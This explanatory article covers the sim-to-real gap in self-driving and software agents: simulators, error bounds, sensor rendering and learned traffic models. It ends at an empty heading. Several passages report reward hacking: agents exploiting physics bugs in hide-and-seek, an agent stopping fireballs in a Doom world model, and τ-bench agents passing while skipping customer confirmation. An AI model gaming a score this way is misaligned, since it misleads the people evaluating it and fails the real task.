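# Training and testing autonomous agents in simulators: the sim-to-real gap in self-driving cars and in software agents

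## What a simulator does and why its results may not hold in reality

A simulator is a program that stands in for a real environment. It takes an agent's actions as input and returns what the agent would observe next. Engineers use simulators to train and test autonomous agents, which are systems that repeatedly observe and act without a person choosing each move. Practice in a simulator is cheap and repeatable, it can run faster than real time, and a crash there hurts nobody. Developers of self-driving cars have used simulators for years, and developers of software agents now use their own kind. Software agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database query or a payment function. In both fields, what an agent learns in a simulator, or how well it scores there, may not hold on real roads or with real customers' accounts.

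### An agent acting in steps

As a car approaches a junction, the agent driving it receives sensor readings and chooses a small movement several times a second. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including a cyclist hidden behind a van. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, which may not include the cyclist. The *action* is the movement the agent chooses. The *transition* is the rule, often partly random, that turns the current state and action into the next state. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, for instance positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision.

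*IGDrivSim* (2024), a driving benchmark, describes Waymax, a research simulator that replays and alters recorded traffic. A scene lasts 9.1 seconds and has 91 time steps, so the agent acts about ten times a second. An action is a change in the car's position and heading, and the transition simply adds that change to the car's previous position and heading.

The same terms fit a customer-service agent that issues a refund. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop where a customer wants to return a $54.04 water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can do only one, the customer wants to hear how much each option would save her and prefers the one that saves more. The agent reads her message, looks up the order, explains the choice, and calls a function that registers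 the return and specifies the credit card for the refund. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) divides the hidden state of this task into a snapshot of the database and the customer's context, which covers who she is, what she has revealed so far, and how far the conversation has got. The agent observes both only indirectly, through tool outputs and messages.

An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by *g* to the power *t*. The discount *g* lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Because most runs involve chance, developers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many runs.

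A simulator for training or testing agents has to supply starting situations, transitions, observations, other participants and a score. *Waymax* (2023) exposes these through two functions, reset and step. Reset loads a scenario and produces the first state. Step takes the current state and every participant's actions and computes the next state, the new observation and the metrics.

| Part | Driving, in Waymax | Refund, in τ-bench |
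|---|---|---|
| Starting situations | Recorded traffic scenes | A filled database and written instructions for the customer |
| Transitions | Updated positions and speeds | Python functions that change the database |
| Observations | Road layout and the motion of road users | Tool outputs and the customer's messages |
| Other participants | The other road users in the scene | A language model playing the customer |
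| Score | Driving metrics at every step | Pass or fail at the end |

Any of the five can be wrong while the others are right. In τ-bench, the agent passes if the final database matches the single correct one and the agent's messages contain the required amounts, here 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass and still break the rules, for example by registering the return without asking the customer to confirm.

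### Two ways for the result to be wrong

The *sim-to-real gap* of a policy is its expected return in the real environment minus its expected return in the simulator. If a policy earns 80 in the simulator and 60 in reality, the gap is −20. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems, calls the size of this difference the "performance gap" and uses "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction matters because a policy that copes with many conditions may perform equally well in two quite different environments.

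A single number for the sim-to-real gap can reflect two separate failures. A *training gap* means that the policy learned the wrong thing, so it does worse in reality than the best policy would. Some theorists use "sim-to-real gap" for this shortfall alone, including Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines it as the best achievable real return minus the trained policy's real return. A *validation gap* means that the test gave a wrong estimate of how a fixed policy performs in reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) addresses how to make that estimate accurate with few trials. This is hard for rare failures even with a good simulator, and in driving it becomes a question of how many test miles are enough.

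A simulator can underestimate how well a policy will perform in reality and still train it poorly. For example, if a simulator makes every road slightly too slippery, a policy trained there may drive timidly and score better in reality than in the simulator, but still drive worse than it would have if trained on realistic roads.

In robotics, policies have scored both lower and higher in simulation than in reality. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports two robot policies for a dish-stacking task that succeeded in 100% of real trials but only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. A third succeeded in 40% of real trials but never in simulation, so a developer relying only on the simulator would have discarded it. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), all five policies scored higher in simulation than on the physical robot arm. Their ranking was the same in both settings, which is enough for choosing among them but not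 for deciding whether the best one is safe to use, since that depends on its absolute score. The matching ranking also covers only five policies, while a training run passes through far more candidates.

### How small errors add up

It would be convenient if a simulator that is nearly right at each step gave returns that are nearly right too. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise reward), says how far that hope can be trusted. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the simulator score behaviour correctly but get the transitions slightly wrong. Call the per-step error *e*, measured in total variation: the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. Then the expected returns of any one policy in the two environments differ by at most

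g·e / (1 − g)²

At each step, the simulator sends at most a fraction *e* of runs to the wrong place. A run in the wrong place can lose or gain at most g/(1 − g) in total future rewards. Such mistakes can occur at every step, and adding them up with discounting contributes another factor of 1/(1 − g).

With *e* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.99, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. A simulator that is 99% right at every step therefore comes with almost no guarantee about the total return. A discount of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which is only ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second.

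The formula overstates the worst case because it counts new errors at every step, even in runs that have already diverged. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) removes this double counting and finds the exact worst case, about 49.7 for these numbers. It also gives an example that reaches this bound. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 100. In the simulator, the agent has a 0.01 probability at each step of slipping into a state with no reward and no exit, which lowers the return to about 50.

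An error bound of 49.7, about half the scale, is still a poor guarantee, and the guarantee is weaker for training. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that performs best in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the error bound, because the simulator may undervalue the better policy and overvalue the worse one. Twice 49.7 is nearly the whole scale. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues for changing how developers train simulators, because the bound is tight and a sharper proof cannot improve it.

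These are worst cases, and a real simulator may do far better, but per-step accuracy alone does not show whether it does. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Removing 30% of the network's weights left 90% of its predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% two seconds ahead. Singh then fine-tuned 18 copies of the network, all of which predicted better than the original at one and at eight steps, and trained walking policies inside them. Thirteen of the 18 produced policies that failed in a separate physics model. That model was also a simulation, which Singh built by hand, so the audit is not direct evidence about hardware. It does show that better one-step prediction can accompany worse policies, which is reason enough to measure transfer instead of inferring it.

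### Why optimising inside a simulator makes matters worse

Training can also lead a policy to exploit the simulator's errors. It selects for high scores, and a policy can score highly either by doing the task well or by benefiting from an error.

Choosing the policy that scores best in a simulator overestimates, on average, how well it will do in reality, even if the simulator's errors are unbiased. For example, if 100 policies would all earn exactly 50 in reality, and a simulator misjudges each one independently by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the top scorer will show about 62 but still earn 50 in reality. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this the simulation optimization bias and shows that it is never negative when the policy is chosen on a finite sample of simulated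 conditions. Sampling more conditions shrinks the bias, which is one argument for domain randomization, the practice of varying the simulator's properties during training.

Errors in a simulator are often systematic, though, so the search can find them again and again. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand cases. In one case, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground. The hiders learned to shove ramps into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

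Agents can exploit subtler flaws in a *world model*, a neural network that learns to generate the next state or observation from the current one and an action. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a world model of the video game Doom, where the task is to dodge fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing, and that even put out fireballs as they formed. This trick does not work in the real game. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they made the model's predictions more random so that its flaws were harder to exploit. The agent then survived an average of 918 time steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

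Even a good simulator will generally rank some policies differently from reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the simulator and reality rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order, unless they order all policies identically or one of them makes no distinctions at all. Such pairs exist even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it does not establish whether a training run would ever encounter such a pair or whether the difference would matter. The paper therefore also gives conditions under which reversals larger than some tolerance are impossible. With a per-step error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1 point of return, the guarantee holds up to an effective horizon of 11 steps, or about one second for a car acting ten times a second.

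### Where the errors come from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap in robotics into four groups.

| Group | What simulators leave out or get wrong | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Bending and flexing bodies, chaotic and random effects, battery voltage, contact and friction, parameter values, numerical integration, human behaviour, wear and heat, detailed shapes | Objects slip, motions overshoot, policies take advantage of unrealistic people |
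| Perception | Lens and lidar artefacts, realistic sensor noise, textures and lighting, details of the robot's own body, exact collision detection | The robot misreads real scenes or applies the wrong force |
| Actuation | Motor delays and dead zones, hidden low-level controllers, power electronics | Jerky, late or unstable movement |
| System design | Lost or delayed messages, safety mechanisms, rewards and resets that are impossible in reality, matching control rates | Freezing, or behaviour outside anything the policy practised |

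Much of the list concerns the physics of moving objects and has no direct equivalent for an agent that calls a refund function, but human behaviour does. Simulated people tend to follow simple patterns and react in basic ways, which can mislead both a car at a crossing and a refund agent talking to an annoyed customer. The last group also applies to software agents, which can meet a delayed reply or a safety check that their practice environment lacked. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues for treating software agents in this way, with one decision process for the simulator and another for the real environment.

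### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers can avoid some of these errors by testing on recordings of the real world. In an *open-loop test*, the developer feeds the agent recorded observations and compares its outputs with what the human driver did, commonly by measuring the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths. The agent's actions don't affect what it observes next, as they do in a *closed-loop test*.

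Open-loop tests need few resources and are reproducible, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with others, or recovery from a mistake. If a car drifts ten centimetres at each step, the test never shows it leaving the road, because the next recorded frame puts it back in its lane. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that such tests often penalise sensible alternatives, such as waiting behind a parked van when the recorded driver went round it. Testing a refund agent on old transcripts has a similar problem, because once the agent asks a different question, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. Closed-loop tests avoid these problems, but their results depend on the simulator's dynamics and its other imperfections.

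*ContinualDrive* (2026) shows how much the choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing matters when developers update a learned driving planner. In six of 12 update runs of one planner, the final version had a lower open-loop error than the original, but it scored worse on all four closed-loop measures in all 12 runs. In one run, the planned path moved about 1.5 metres closer to the recorded one over eight seconds, while a closed-loop driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. Open-loop error still ranked the runs much as the closed-loop score did, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But a developer who used it to approve updates would have approved six planners that drove worse than the original.

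## Simulating what the car's sensors see

A closed-loop test needs new sensor data at every step. If the car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did or takes another lane, no recorded frame shows the road from its new position, so the simulator has to generate one. Waymax avoids this problem by giving the policy a list of road users and their positions. Testing a whole driving system, including the part that finds those road users, requires raw sensor data, which for a robotaxi usually means camera images and *lidar*. A lidar sends out laser pulses, times their reflections and returns a cloud of points with distances.

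Developers produce simulated sensor data by building a virtual world by hand, reconstructing a recorded drive, or training a generative model on driving video.

### Hand-built worlds

CARLA, an open simulator released in 2017, runs on a game engine. Artists model roads, buildings and cars as meshes of triangles and give each surface a material. At every step, the engine places a virtual camera at the car's current position, projects the triangles onto the image and computes each pixel's colour from the material and the lights. For lidar, the simulator follows a ray along each laser beam and returns the distance to the first surface it meets. Because the scene's geometry is known exactly, the simulator can also label every object perfectly.

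A game engine can still render the scene well when the car goes somewhere unexpected, because the meshes are modelled from every side. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares simulators and credits CARLA with new viewpoints, all-round views of vehicles and real-time speed, but not with photorealism. It also criticises the time and labour that hand-made scenes take. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) attributes the unrealistic appearance to hand-crafted materials and approximate physics.

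*NeuralSRender* (2026) gives an idea of how much that appearance hurts training. The experiment trained object detectors on video from CARLA scenes and tested them on real photographs. Detectors trained on the video as the engine drew it scored 35.1 out of 100, while those trained on video restyled by a video-generating model scored 40.6. The score counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one well enough.

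### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Reconstruction builds the 3D scene from recordings of a real drive instead of relying on artists. The input is the camera images, often with lidar points, together with the sensors' positions and boxes around the moving vehicles. An optimiser adjusts a 3D model of the scene until images rendered from it match the recorded ones. The simulator can then render the scene from positions the real car never occupied.

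One such model is the *neural radiance field*, or NeRF, a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a density and a colour. To make a pixel, the simulator follows a ray from the camera into the scene and samples points along it. A sample with density *s* on a stretch of ray of length *d* has opacity *a* = 1 − exp(−*s·d*). Chen, Haines and colleagues (2025), in *SaLF*, give the rule for blending the samples' colours *c* into the pixel's colour *C*:

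C = Σ Tᵢ aᵢ cᵢ, where Tᵢ = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ is the share of the ray that nearer samples have not yet blocked. If a ray passes through exhaust smoke with opacity 0.2 and then meets a car with opacity 0.9, the smoke supplies 20% of the pixel's colour, the car supplies 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and whatever lies behind the car supplies the remaining 8%. Applying the same weights to distances gives a lidar reading.

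Sampling a network along every ray is slow. *3D Gaussian splatting* replaces the network with millions of soft, coloured ellipsoids, each with a position, orientation, size, opacity and a colour that varies with viewing direction. The renderer projects them onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them by the same rule. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on one graphics card, their splatting simulator HUGSIM rendered 89 images a second, compared with 2.6 for NeuRAD, a NeRF-based system. Both methods can model each vehicle separately from the background, so a simulator can move it along a new path.

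Standard splatting assumes an ideal pinhole camera, so it is hard to apply to lidar. A lidar that turns ten times a second on a car moving at 30 metres a second travels three metres during each sweep, which distorts the point cloud. The method of Chen and colleagues can reproduce this distortion because it stores the scene in small cubes that the simulator can either project like ellipsoids or probe with rays. HUGSIM outputs only camera images.

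Reconstruction is weakest when the simulated car leaves the recorded path, because many different 3D models reproduce the recorded images equally well. A piece of lane marking at the wrong height can look right from the original lane but distorted from the next one. HUGSIM therefore keeps the ellipsoids that represent the road surface nearly flat. Choosing by pixel accuracy on the recorded drive would select the version without this constraint, even though its lanes are distorted. When Zhou and colleagues removed the constraint, pixel accuracy near the recorded path rose slightly, from 27.4 to 28.0 decibels, but images from shifted positions became less realistic (0.249 instead of 0.196 on a measure where lower is better).

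Other gaps come from the limits of the original recording. A reconstructed parked car may lack its far side because no camera saw it, which is why HUGSIM inserts vehicles scanned from all around. Lighting is often part of the reconstructed surface, so a car moved from sun into shade stays sunlit unless the simulator corrects the lighting. NVIDIA's *Physical AI at NeurIPS 2025* describes a tool that uses a generative model to repair blurs and holes in such scenes. The repair can look convincing even though no camera recorded what now fills the hole.

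### Generating the road from a learned model

A generative world model can supply the whole image in this way. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that works with AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open closed-loop simulator, in place of AlpaSim's usual splatting renderer. NVIDIA trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving. Each step of a simulation runs as follows:

1. The driving policy chooses an action, and AlpaSim computes the car's new position.
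2. AlpaSim draws a plain diagram of the scene from that position, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users.
3. The model combines the diagram with a text description of weather and light and a memory of earlier frames. At the start it also receives one camera image.
4. It generates the next eight frames for a single front camera, or sixteen frames when it generates four camera views together, and the policy receives them.

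Because the model has learned from many drives, it can generate a snowstorm or a mattress on a car roof on a road where neither was ever filmed. It can also generate things that should not be there, because the diagram fixes the lanes and boxes but the model generates the pixels. If it fails to draw a pedestrian who is in the diagram and the car hits that pedestrian, the simulator will score a collision with someone who never appeared in the policy's images. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call a simulated failure that does not recur in reality a false alarm. The opposite error, false confidence, would arise if the model drew a cyclist at night more clearly than a real camera would show her.

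The model can also drift. It builds each frame partly on frames it generated earlier, so a flaw can persist and grow. Li and colleagues note that these models generate flat images without an underlying 3D scene, so an object's position can be inconsistent from one frame to the next. OmniDreams uses its memory of past frames and links between the camera views to limit both effects.

Training data also limits what a simulator can show. People mostly drive safely, so recordings rarely show the view through the windscreen after a reckless swerve, but a simulator must generate that view when the policy being tested swerves recklessly. *ReSim* (2025) therefore adds hazardous driving from a conventional simulator to its real recordings. Its step-by-step image generation is still slow.

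### The Waymo World Model and Apollo World

The robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. Waymo built it on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which had learned from a very large and varied collection of video. The company then trained it further to turn that knowledge into camera images and into lidar data like that from Waymo's own sensors.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. Driving inputs let them rerun a recorded event with the car driving differently, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Scene layouts set the roads, traffic signals and other road users. Text prompts change the weather or time of day, or create a new scene, such as one with a tornado or an elephant in the road. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would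 have recorded in the same place.

Waymo says it prefers this to splatting because reconstructions break down visually when the new route strays too far from the original drive and the necessary observations are missing, while a fully learned model stays realistic and consistent. The HUGSIM results support the claim about reconstructions. The claim about learned models is harder to assess, since a generated street corner may look realistic but differ from the real one. Waymo's announcement includes many examples but no measurement of how differently its driving system responds to generated and real data. Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable, and presents a more efficient version of the model for them. The dashcam feature would be especially hard for outsiders to check because, according to *Sensor2Sensor* (2026), which describes a similar conversion, no public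 dataset holds the same scenes recorded by both kinds of sensor.

Baidu's Apollo World, launched on 3 November 2026, has much the same outputs. It generates camera and lidar streams in real time, and simulated cars and pedestrians react to the vehicle. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Baidu trained it on more than a billion frames and emphasises complete trips over single manoeuvres. Each new version of the driving system needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average. According to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, so it could cover that distance in about a week. This doesn't establish how many real kilometres a simulated one can replace. As with Waymo, the reported figures describe scale and include no comparison between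 real and simulated sensor data.

### Running the same network on real and simulated data

A developer can compare simulated sensor data with real data by taking a recorded drive, simulating the same sensors at the same moments, and running the same perception or planning network on both versions. Any systematic difference in the outputs comes from the simulated data, because everything else is the same.

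Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, did this for 111 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They used NeuRAD to reconstruct each scene from some of its frames and render the others. They left out night scenes and heavy rain because no available method could handle lens flare or spray. They then ran three object detectors, all trained on real images, on the real and simulated versions of the rendered frames. The first two columns below give detection accuracy out of 100. The third gives the agreement between a detector's outputs on the two versions, where 100 would mean identical detections.

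| Detector | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on simulated images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

Agreement adds information because a detector could find half the cars in each version, but not the same ones. The table also shows how a simulator can mislead a developer choosing between networks. PETR and BEVFormer are almost equal on real images, but BEVFormer is far ahead on simulated ones.

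The size of the gap depends on the network being tested as well as on rendering quality. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) used the same renderer on 14 nuScenes sequences and found that UniAD, a network that both perceives and plans, detected objects practically as well in rendered images as in real ones. A second such network, VAD, lost about three points. The sample is much smaller, but it shows that one renderer can be adequate for one network and poor for another. When Lindström and colleagues included rendered images in the detectors' training, FCOS3D's accuracy on simulated images rose from 13.5 to 23.5, while its accuracy on real images fell by one point. The detector had learned to tolerate the flaws in the rendered images. A developer who uses this remedy has to put the retrained detector in the car, because otherwise the system tested in simulation will differ from the one on the road.

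To test planning, Li and colleagues fed UniAD real images and then images from four simulators. Its planned path missed the reference path by an average of 0.76 metres with real images and 0.94 metres with HUGSIM's. The minimum time to a collision fell from 3.5 seconds with real images to 2.8 with HUGSIM's, so a developer relying on HUGSIM would have thought the planner more dangerous than it was. Li and colleagues' own simulator came closest to the real figures, at 0.82 metres and 3.3 seconds, but this result deserves some caution because they were comparing their own simulator with its competitors.

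A simulated frame can be compared with a real one only where the real car drove. To test other positions, Lindström and colleagues moved the simulated car sideways and adjusted the expected detections to match. For a version of BEVFormer that they had adapted to rendered images, agreement fell from 77 on the recorded path to 68 at one metre and 60 at two. Part of that drop may be legitimate, since a car two metres to the left has a different view of what is behind a van ahead. A simulated scene with an elephant in the road has no real counterpart, so the check is least available for the rare scenes that make generative models attractive.

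A closed-loop score alone cannot show how good the simulated images are, because it also depends on how well the planner drives. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 433 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim. Four published planners that had never trained in the simulator failed at least half of the scenes. The study warns that their scores reflect the mismatch between real and simulated data as much as the planners themselves. But a planner's own limitations can also lower its score. Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance model that cannot take turns at junctions, scored 0.377 out of 1. After the researchers gave it route information and trained it further on logs of human driving, it scored 0.766 before any training in AlpaSim. Training in AlpaSim then raised its score to 0.907.

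AlpaSim's runs can be useful even when their scores are inaccurate. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses paired real and simulated runs to estimate real-world performance more precisely, and NVIDIA reports that adding AlpaSim runs cut the variance of such estimates by up to 83%. This reduction requires the simulated scores to rise and fall with the real ones, which they can do even if they are consistently too low.

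### Why realistic looks are neither necessary nor sufficient

A simulated image can look fine to a person and still make a network perform worse. Lindström and colleagues turned the simulated cameras by up to 180 degrees. The images did not noticeably deteriorate, but at 90 degrees the accuracy of a network that maps lane lines and road edges fell from 24.6 to 5.2. Adding rotated views to its training raised accuracy to 17.3, so much of the failure came from the unfamiliar angle. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar result for a planner, whose perception hardly changed on synthetic views while its planning score fell more sharply.

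Restyling can also help one task and harm another. In the *NeuralSRender* experiment, one set of videos kept only the depth of the CARLA scenes, and the generator supplied the rest. Detectors trained on these videos scored 30.9, compared with 35.1 for detectors trained on the plain game-engine images. But the same videos raised the score of a network that labels every pixel from 32.4 to 37.4.

A simulator can also look worse but preserve a driving system's behaviour better. Chen and colleagues compared their simulator with UniSim, an earlier NeRF-based one. Theirs scored worse on perceived image difference (0.344 for its better version, against 0.288, where lower is better) and had slightly larger lidar errors. But when they ran a full driving system on 187 real highway sequences and simulated versions of them, the endpoints of its five-second plans differed between real and simulated sequences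 by 0.83 metres with their simulator and 0.99 metres with UniSim. Detections also agreed more closely with their simulator. They measured appearance and behaviour on different datasets, so this reversal is only suggestive, and a shift of 0.83 metres is still large for a car in a lane.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, argue that photorealism is unnecessary for training because driving depends more on geometry and motion than on textures and lighting. They replaced rendered scenes with simple drawings of labelled objects and ranked first on four driving benchmarks. Their method also aligns the network's internal features for drawings with those for real images, so the result does not show that drawings would be enough without that step.

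Better images are still a reasonable sign of a smaller gap when the renderer and network stay the same, but they are much weaker evidence when either changes. Across scenes rendered with NeuRAD, Lindström and colleagues found that two standard measures of perceptual realism correlated closely with BEVFormer's agreement. *SimScale* (2025) found that training on simulated data with higher visual fidelity produced better planners.

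A small average error can also hide much larger ones. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the distance to obstacles measured by simulated lidar was off by 11 centimetres on average but by more than a metre at worst. Whether a metre matters depends on the test. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) think a simulator good enough for testing planning may be useless for testing perception, where shadows, reflections and sensor quirks matter. Few studies trace an error from the sensor to the outcome. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety.

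## Simulating other road users

Realistic camera and lidar data are of little use in a test if the other drivers behave unrealistically. The simplest way to control them is *log replay*. Engineers run a new version of the driving software on a recorded scene, and every other road user repeats what it did in the recording. This needs no model of human behaviour, and the movements are real. But people made them around a car running the old software, and the new version may drive differently.

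### A crash that log replay creates

Suppose the recorded car and the car behind it both travelled at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The new software brakes at 4 m/s², perhaps because it has detected a child near the kerb, but the replayed follower carries on at 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by ½ × 4 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds, so the follower hits the car after about 2.7 seconds, at a relative speed of about 11 m/s. Almost any real driver would have braked, so the collision is not evidence against the software.

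Log replay can also hide mistakes. If a recorded driver happened to slow down before a junction, the replayed driver slows down there too, even when the new software pulls out in a way that would have surprised her.

Some benchmarks reduce false alarms by counting only *at-fault* collisions, those the tested car caused. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ran one driving policy against replayed traffic in 10,000 scenes. It collided in 2.0% of them but was at fault in only 0.7%. The replayed traffic still does not react, though, and in a harder set of 200 scenes, some of the collisions counted as at-fault came from replayed cars that cut in too abruptly for the tested car to avoid them.

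### Drivers that follow a formula

A follower that reacts at all would remove the crash in the example. The usual choice is the *Intelligent Driver Model*, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed *v* and the gap *s* to the car ahead:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v₀* is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, and δ is usually 4. The gap the driver wants is

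s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

where *s₀* is the gap at a standstill, *T* is the following time, Δv is the closing speed and *b* is a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road the last term of the acceleration formula vanishes, and the car speeds up until it reaches *v₀*. When the actual gap falls well below the wanted one, that term dominates and the car brakes.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) lists typical values: *v₀* = 30 m/s, *s₀* = 2 m, *T* = 1.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 3 m/s². With these, the desired gap for the follower in the example is 2 + 15 × 1.5 = 24.5 metres, but the actual gap is only 15. The follower brakes at about 3.5 m/s² before the car ahead has slowed, and stops about two metres behind it. This avoids the false crash, but the follower no longer behaves like the recorded driver, who accepted a gap of 15 metres.

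Traffic of this kind keeps to its lane and is predictable and cooperative, which makes tests easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) gives the example of nuPlan Val14, a widely used planning benchmark on which a planner that follows its lane and checks 15 candidate speed profiles for collisions beats several learned planners. It never needs to negotiate with another driver.

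### Models learned from recorded traffic

Hand-written rules leave out most of what people do, so developers also train models on recordings of real traffic. Many leading models predict the next movement the way a language model predicts the next word. SMART, published in 2024, has a vocabulary of half-second movements. Given the map and everyone's recent motion, it assigns a probability to each possible next movement for each road user. The simulator samples one movement per road user, updates all the positions, and runs the model again.

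A model trained only on recordings gets no training on the results of its own small errors, which can build up as the simulation runs. A refinement called CAT-K has the model generate several plausible next movements during training and selects the one closest to the recording. The model is thus trained to return to realistic behaviour after it has drifted.

This training cannot recover what the recording car's sensors missed. If a driver ahead brakes for an obstacle the sensors did not detect, the recording contains the braking but not its cause. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) that models learn from such cases to stop for no reason.

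### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

A *sim agent* is a simulated road user that reacts to the car under test. The main public comparison of sim agents is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, whose rules appear on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded motion, and must generate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds, each covering every car, pedestrian and cyclist present at the start. They must also model the self-driving car separately from everyone else, so that the traffic model could in principle work with a new release of the driving software.

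Many futures could follow from the same second of history, but the recording contains only one. The challenge therefore measures how likely the recorded future is under the distribution of simulated ones. Suppose 24 of the 32 futures give a cyclist roughly the recorded speed at one time step, and 8 of the 32 do so at the next. The likelihoods are 0.75 and 0.25. Over *N* steps with likelihoods p₁ to p_N, the score for that feature is their geometric mean:

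(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

For these two steps it is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43. The scoring program averages over road users and then takes a weighted mean of ten features. Four describe motion (speed, turning rate, and the acceleration of each), and three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision). The other three are driving off the road, distance to the road edge, and running red lights, which Waymo added in 2025. Collisions carry extra weight because they are safety-critical (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026).

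In July 2026, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, listed these scores from the 2025 leaderboard, with the recorded future itself for comparison:

| Sim agents | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.3985 | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 | 0.4940 | 0.8109 | 0.9194 |
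| The recorded future | 0.8330 | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 |

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced SMART-R1, which adds reinforcement learning to SMART. The bottom row comes from a 2024 paper and may predate the latest changes to the metric, but it suggests the practical ceiling is well below 1. Traditional simulators score lower. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 metric for SUMO, a simulator built on hand-written models.

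Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, trained a version of SMART directly on the challenge's metric and reached 0.7867. That figure assumes a perfect red-light score, so it can't be compared with the scores in the table. TrajTok scored 0.7861 under the same assumption. The researchers warn that scores may be levelling off partly because the metric is inadequate, not because simulated traffic has become as realistic as it can be.

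### What the score leaves out

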